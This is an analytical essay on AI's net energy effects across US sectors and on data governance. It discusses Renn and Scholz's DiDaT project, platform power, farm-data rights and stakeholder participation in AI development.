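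AI affects energy use beyond data centres because it also changes how much energy its users need. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for the United States in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*. They identified the jobs AI could affect, matched them to the energy use of three sectors, and ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about efficiency and demand. With full adoption, commercial buildings would use 0.22 quads less energy (one quad is about 293 TWh), while industry would use 1.25 quads more and transport 1.12 quads more. The net increase of 2.16 quads is about 6% of the three sectors' energy use and over three times what US data centres used in 2023.

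In this model, offices and shops save energy because cheaper services don't make people want much more floor space. The savings are small, since finishing a report faster doesn't reduce the building's heating or lighting. In industry and freight, the model assumes that lower costs lead to much more production and transport.

That assumption largely determines the result. The researchers use "rebound" to mean the growth in activity, which would be 20% in the factory example, rather than the share of the saving lost. Converted to the formula above, their central estimates for industry and transport imply rebounds of more than 200%. Some of their sources support large effects, such as a study in which ride-hailing increased the distance driven by 50–150%. But they also cite a long-run rebound of only about 32% for road transport, and they say that nobody has yet estimated rebounds from AI in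 these sectors. With more cautious assumptions, the increase falls to about 1.1 quads. AI use in industry and transport is still under 1% on their measure, so almost all of the predicted increase has yet to happen.

The IEA expects AI-driven growth mainly in knowledge-intensive services, where extra output needs relatively little energy. Renn and his colleagues expect the largest effects in factories and freight. The optimists are much more likely to be right if AI is used mostly in offices than if it makes transport and manufactured goods a lot cheaper.

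### Measurements that would decide the question

Several kinds of data would help to decide between the three positions:

- **Total energy use in comparable factories.** Researchers could follow factories that adopt digital systems and similar ones that don't for several years, and record output, energy per unit and the energy used by the new equipment. If total use falls without special rules, this supports the optimists. If it falls only where energy is expensive or regulation is strict, Renn and Beier are right. If it fails to fall even there, the case for limits becomes much stronger.
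- **Output across a whole industry.** A factory that sells 20% more may have taken the orders from a less efficient competitor. The industry as a whole then produces no more than before, and what looks like a rebound in one factory is a further saving.
- **The response of demand to lower prices.** He and colleagues consider this the most important missing quantity and want statistical agencies to add questions about AI to their energy surveys. Freight would be a good place to start, because their model predicts the largest percentage increase there.
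- **Energy use by type of AI task.** The median prompt can become 33 times more efficient while a small number of very demanding tasks use most of the electricity. AI companies would need to publish their total energy use, the number of tasks of each type, and the share that goes into training.
- **The lifetime and replacement of devices.** This would show whether e-readers, video calls and similar products replace something or are just added to what people already use. It would also give figures for materials, which energy statistics leave out.
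- **Trials of sufficiency.** Some households could receive software that makes their heating more efficient, and others the same software together with a limit on total energy use. Researchers would also have to track what the households do with the money they save, because a family that spends it on a flight could use more energy than it saved at home.

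## Who controls data and algorithms, and can joint design restrain them?

Much of the data that would settle the dispute over energy use belongs to private companies, which decide how much of it to publish. Renn discussed this kind of control in his 2023 editorial for the GAIA special issue *Sustainable Digitalization*, written after ChatGPT appeared. He divides digitalisation into three stages: automation, algorithmisation and autonomous systems. In a bank, for example, automation means a computer carries out a payment a clerk has approved. In what Renn calls algorithmisation, algorithms take over judgements and decisions, such as who gets a loan. An autonomous system would handle the whole loan, from the first offer to the last reminder, and choose its own steps.

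Renn writes that ChatGPT brought progress in these stages to the wider society. He counts abuse of power and a possible loss of autonomy among the systemic risks, but doesn't explain in his one-page editorial how either would happen.

### Abuse of power and loss of autonomy

Large online platforms can gain power over small firms long before anyone abuses it. Scholz, Beckedahl and colleagues (2021), in *DiDaT Weißbuch*, a white paper that Renn co-edited, describe how these platforms are overtaking small firms in customer relations, traditionally one of their strengths. The platforms have market data, personal profiles and learning algorithms. More customers bring more data, which improves the recommendations, which attract more customers. Once a small shop gets most of its orders through a platform, the platform's owner can raise the fees or move the shop down the search results, and the shop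 has no way to check why.

Governments can abuse such power too. *Sustainability powered by digitalization* (Steig, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of satellite data on the Brazilian Amazon. Officials under President Lula da Silva used the data to halt deforestation, but the government of Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019, used the same data to obscure how much forest was disappearing.

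People can lose autonomy even when no one intends harm. A farmer might follow a program's advice on seed and fertiliser because it is usually right. After ten years, the farmer may no longer have the experience to notice when the advice is wrong, so it has in effect become a decision. People also lose autonomy when they have no acceptable alternative. Scholz and colleagues describe a legal dilemma in Germany, where people have a basic right to digital self-determination, but ordinary users can't go online without someone exploiting their personal data.

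Neither risk is automatically systemic in Renn's sense. A platform that overcharges shops does ordinary economic harm, but the risk becomes systemic when many vital services rely on the same few companies, as with the makers of digital equipment. Loss of autonomy is more gradual, but it makes recovery harder because people who have forgotten how to work without the software can't take over when it fails.

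In the IDEES article, Renn and colleagues measure concentration by country. They give the 2017 figure for ten economies in technology manufacturing and report that the United States, China, Germany, South Korea and Japan accounted for 74% of robot installations in 2018. These figures are now out of date, and they were never a good measure of control over data. A German factory can own hundreds of robots and still depend on a foreign manufacturer to read the robots' data or change their software. To measure control, researchers would have to find out who stores the data, who can read it and who can alter the algorithm.

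### DiDaT as an experiment in joint design

Renn had already tried joint design on these questions. He and Roland Scholz launched DiDaT, short for "Digital Data as a Subject of Transdisciplinary Processes", in Potsdam in March 2019. According to RIFS's *Transdisciplinary Project to Investigate the Unintended Side Effects of Digitalisation* (2019), they wanted to give society guidance on using digital data responsibly, embed the results in practice and encourage follow-up projects. DiDaT's *Den Umgang mit digitalen Daten gestalten* (2021), the invitation to the presentation of the project's white paper, names two further leaders: Markus Beckedahl of netzpolitik.org, a digital rights website, and Stephan Noller, an entrepreneur from the German digital industry association.

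About 75 scientists and 75 practitioners worked together for two years, and the organisers aimed for equal numbers of each in every committee. The white paper covers five fields: mobility, health, farming, small and medium-sized firms, and social media. Two more groups, on cybercrime and on trustworthy information, were to publish separately. The participants chose 24 "unseens", or unintended side effects, as examples and worked out their causes, possible measures and the conflicts between goals. In health, for instance, many companies are launching apps whose benefits neither patients nor doctors can judge.

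The main product was what Scholz calls "socially robust orientations". These must combine practical experience with scientific knowledge, agree with current research and be clear enough that most of the people affected could accept them. They must also state what is unknown and who produced them. Reviewers sent in 199 comments, and staff of the federal data protection commissioner checked each chapter against the law. The pandemic prevented larger in-person meetings after June 2020, which was a handicap because the method depends on trust between people with opposing interests.

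Scholz, Beckedahl and colleagues (2021), in *DiDaT-Roadmap*, turn the results into ten signposts:

1. a plan to stop the illegal collection of personal data, for example through hidden tracking
2. a clearer legal understanding of data as an intangible good
3. rules on who may use data that several parties helped to produce
4. bodies that link the state, civil society, science and business with the big technology companies
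5. a clearing house that explains fake news and other forgeries to the public
6. an institution to keep digital transport infrastructure a public good
7. independent assessment of digital health apps
8. procedures for classifying data by how much protection they need
9. better digital skills throughout society
10. a framework for the digital economy that deals openly with conflicts between goals.

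### Who gets the data from a combine harvester?

A combine harvester illustrates the third signpost. It collects data while it works a farmer's field. The manufacturer wants the operating data, and the companies that sold the farmer seed and other supplies are interested too. Combined data from many farms can also help predict market prices and supplies, so they have both commercial and public value.

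The law doesn't easily settle who controls farm data. Scholz and colleagues point out that a farmer is both a business and a private person, so harvest data reveal personal income and fall under data protection. But when they wrote, business data had no rules comparable to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data.

Dividing the uses of the data makes more sense than giving one party sole control. If the farmer alone controlled the data, the manufacturer might not learn about a fault that affects thousands of machines. If the manufacturer alone controlled it, the farmer could lose years of field records by switching brands, which is the kind of path dependency Renn warns about. Under a divided arrangement, the farmer could receive a full copy and decide who sees the yields, the manufacturer could use engine data for repairs and safety, and a public agency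 could publish regional totals. Scholz and colleagues call for rules on how to allocate use, but the signpost doesn't propose a specific division like this one.

Joint design suits this case fairly well because the parties are easy to identify, each knows something the others don't, and their interests conflict only in part. But the manufacturer starts with more power. It builds the sensors and writes the contract, and a farmer who rejects the terms still needs a harvester before it rains.

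### Negotiating with the "Big Five"

The inequality is much greater in the fourth signpost, which concerns Google, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook. Scholz and colleagues regard these companies as economic actors operating above the level of states. They propose "hinge" institutions, in which the companies would meet representatives of government, civil society, science and the rest of business. These institutions could work on rules for removing content and for admitting and excluding users, and on a way to settle urgent disputes between companies and users or public authorities.

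A company might willingly accept this in a dispute over a blocked account, because it loses little if the user wins and an outside decision protects it from accusations of bias. It has much less reason to compromise on personal profiles for advertising if its income depends on them. The bodies are called advisory councils in the signpost's heading, and Scholz and colleagues don't say what would happen if a company ignored the advice or didn't take part. Companies that do take part could also gain influence over rules that parliaments would otherwise write without them.

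### What became of the proposals

There is no clear evidence that any government or company adopted a DiDaT proposal. The white paper left that step to later discussions, which were supposed to produce decisions, voluntary commitments and regulations. The programme for the launch on 2 March 2021 included handing the white paper to the federal data protection commissioner, Deutsche Telekom and civil society, but receiving it would not commit them to its proposals. *Transdisciplinary knowledge integration PART II* (Scholz, Köckler and colleagues, 2023) looks back on the five groups mainly to explain how such processes can better combine different kinds of knowledge.

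Some later laws resemble the signposts. The EU's Data Act of 2023 lets users of connected machines access the data their machines generate and share it with others, which covers much of the harvester case. In *Sustainable Digitalization*, Maike Gossen and Otmar Lell describe the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which bans the use of sensitive data for targeted advertising and holds platforms responsible for their effects on society. The resemblance doesn't prove that the white paper influenced these laws, and the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, before the white paper came out.

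### The objection from power

Steig and colleagues give a reason why proposals like these might achieve little. They argue that existing power structures shape digital solutions, which then reinforce those structures, and that this cycle blocks sustainability. They trace the cycle through knowledge, governance and the technology itself.

- **Knowledge.** Decisions come to rest on what sensors can measure, and other knowledge drops out. Machine learning could cut the water used for irrigation by an estimated 20–30%, for example, but treating water as an optimisation task distracts from the reasons why people use so much of it.
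- **Governance.** Governments, technology companies and some environmental groups can all agree on making things more efficient, because it lets them carry on largely as before. More disruptive ideas, such as redistribution or less growth, then get little attention.
- **Technology.** Designers' early choices lock users in, while the mining and waste behind the devices, mostly in poorer countries, stay out of sight.

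They are also sceptical of much of what is called participation. In some "smart city" projects, citizens take part by signing up to an online platform or supplying data, with no chance to discuss alternatives. Steig and colleagues want citizens to monitor and influence how governments steer digitalisation, and marginalised groups to be able to refuse a technology altogether. Like the *Digital Reset* group, they would challenge the dominant companies directly, and they speak of "disempowering dominant actors". One co-author, Jörg Radtke, works at RIFS, Renn's old institute.

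DiDaT already meets part of this objection. Its participants asked who owns data and who profits from them. They named the most powerful companies, described them as oligopolists that naturally pursue their own global success, and put illegal tracking first on their list. Civil society was also represented among the project's leaders.

Other parts of the objection still apply. The participants were experts and representatives of organised groups, and ordinary citizens had no comparable role. The organisers wanted neutral facilitators, who can make a discussion fair but can't remove the advantage of a company that owns the data. An orientation has to be acceptable to most of those affected, which favours proposals that powerful participants can accept. Because the project focused on how to use data responsibly, participants had less opportunity to ask whether a problem needs a digital solution.

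Steig and colleagues describe their analysis as illustrative and not empirically grounded, so their examples show that participation can be hollow but not how often it is. They also accept that regulating technology companies requires coercive decisions by the state. Yet governments belong to the coalition that, on their account, promotes digital fixes. It is unclear why governments would act against their partners unless voters or social movements forced them to.

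They mention one kind of joint control that does seem to work. Some free-software projects, such as Debian, have democratic committees, and Ubuntu has councils for its users. But anyone who dislikes a decision in such a project can copy the code and start a rival version. A shop that depends on a marketplace has no similar option, because it can't take the marketplace's customers with it if it leaves.

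### Participation in AI development

Research on AI development gives a better idea of what happens when companies are free to decide how to involve others. In *More sustainable artificial intelligence systems through stakeholder involvement*, Kunkel, Schmelzle and colleagues (2023) reviewed six frameworks for sustainable software, two of them specifically for AI. Stakeholders are the people and groups with an interest in a system, including those who never use it but are affected by it. The frameworks generally recommended involving them, but left it unclear who should take part, how, when and why. One measured involvement by the number of workshops, which a company could easily increase without changing its product.

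Renn's co-author Beier was one of the researchers, so this criticism doesn't come from opponents of joint design. The six frameworks aren't a representative sample, and the review covers advice rather than practice. Kunkel and colleagues still expect outsiders to help, particularly by asking what a system is for. Engineers can, for example, build an AI system that uses very little electricity but is meant to sell people more goods through targeted advertising.

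Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, did look at practice. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector and found five expected benefits of involving stakeholders:

- a shift in decision-making power
- a better understanding of the system's social setting
- earlier warning of risks
- more understanding and trust
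- public scrutiny.

They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one specific system each, and interviewed ten of them. Companies consulted stakeholders mainly to please customers or comply with rules. Kallina and colleagues conclude that established practice largely fails to deliver the benefits described in the guidance, and that commercial interests discourage companies from going further.

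Most of the survey's participants came from an online platform for paid research, and the interviewees had volunteered, so the results can't show how common each practice is across the industry. But the finding about motives is plausible, and it matters for Renn's proposal. If companies involve others when it helps sales or when a rule requires it, an invitation to joint design will probably change little where it threatens their income. A legal duty could change more, provided that it also covers what participants are allowed to decide, because companies could otherwise comply by holding more workshops.

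### Self-organisation within guard rails

Renn's work with the thermodynamicist Klaus Lucas seems at first to weigh against stricter rules. RIFS's *Insights from Complexity Science* (2021) summarises a study in which Renn and Lucas argue that digitalisation concentrates economic and creative power in a few large actors, who can pursue their interests with little democratic oversight. Yet they recommend more trust in self-organisation, meaning cooperation that develops without anyone directing it. They draw on models from physics and chemistry, in which patterns emerge from many small interactions, and argue that newcomers to a society can likewise bring new solutions if given the chance to cooperate.

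The analogy is weak for digital markets because their self-organisation often leads to concentration. People join the network their friends use, and sellers go where the buyers are. Unlike molecules, large companies can also lobby to change the laws that govern them.

But Lucas and Renn want self-organisation to take place within guard rails based on human rights, and they consider it vital that institutions can enforce the rules and punish violations. Such enforcement, however, has been a weak point of European data policy. Gossen and Lell quote the European Parliament's 2021 verdict that the GDPR suffered from "uneven and sometimes nonexistent enforcement".

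On this reading, parliament would decide what nobody may bargain away, such as a farmer's right to the harvest records, and the parties would use joint design to negotiate the rest, such as formats, fees and delays. Steig and colleagues also want to combine state decisions with citizens' initiatives, so they are closer to Renn than their language suggests. They cite evaluations of Local Agenda 21, a programme of local sustainability plans, which found that stakeholder participation did not automatically give environmental concerns enough weight, so the state may have to correct for this. The main remaining disagreement is about the order of steps. Renn would bring the dominant companies into negotiations now, whereas Steig and colleagues think real change requires taking power away from them.

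### Renn on AI since ChatGPT

Renn's texts deal mostly with data, platforms and algorithms, and only briefly with AI. The 2023 editorial has a single sentence on ChatGPT. The DiDaT roadmap is more concrete. It discusses deepfakes, which are forgeries made with AI, and so takes up the worry about political manipulation that Grunwald and Renn expressed in 2018. There, Scholz, Renn and their co-authors wrote that neither people nor AI programs could reliably detect deepfakes, and suggested an independent foundation to explain important forgeries and help the victims.

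None of this shows how joint design would work for a company that trains a general-purpose AI model. In the harvester case, the organisers could list everyone with a claim to the data and invite them. A general-purpose model may affect translators, pupils, patients and programmers in dozens of countries, and its developers can't foresee all its uses. Any group small enough to negotiate would leave out most of the people affected.

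In the slides for his June 2025 lecture, Renn mentions echo chambers, where people hear only opinions like their own, as a difficulty for communicating about risks. The slides' list of systemic risks leaves out AI and other digital technology, but slides are only an outline, so the omission doesn't show that he had changed his mind since 2023.

Renn still believes in participation and proposes round tables for organised interests and citizens' assemblies for people outside these groups. The assemblies would make up for DiDaT's reliance on experts and representatives, which is one of its weaknesses. But Renn calls it decisive that all positions are included and that everyone agrees on the rules for reaching a decision. A company that profits from the present arrangement could therefore delay the process indefinitely by withholding its agreement, unless a parliament or regulator sets a deadline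 and makes the decision itself if the talks fail.
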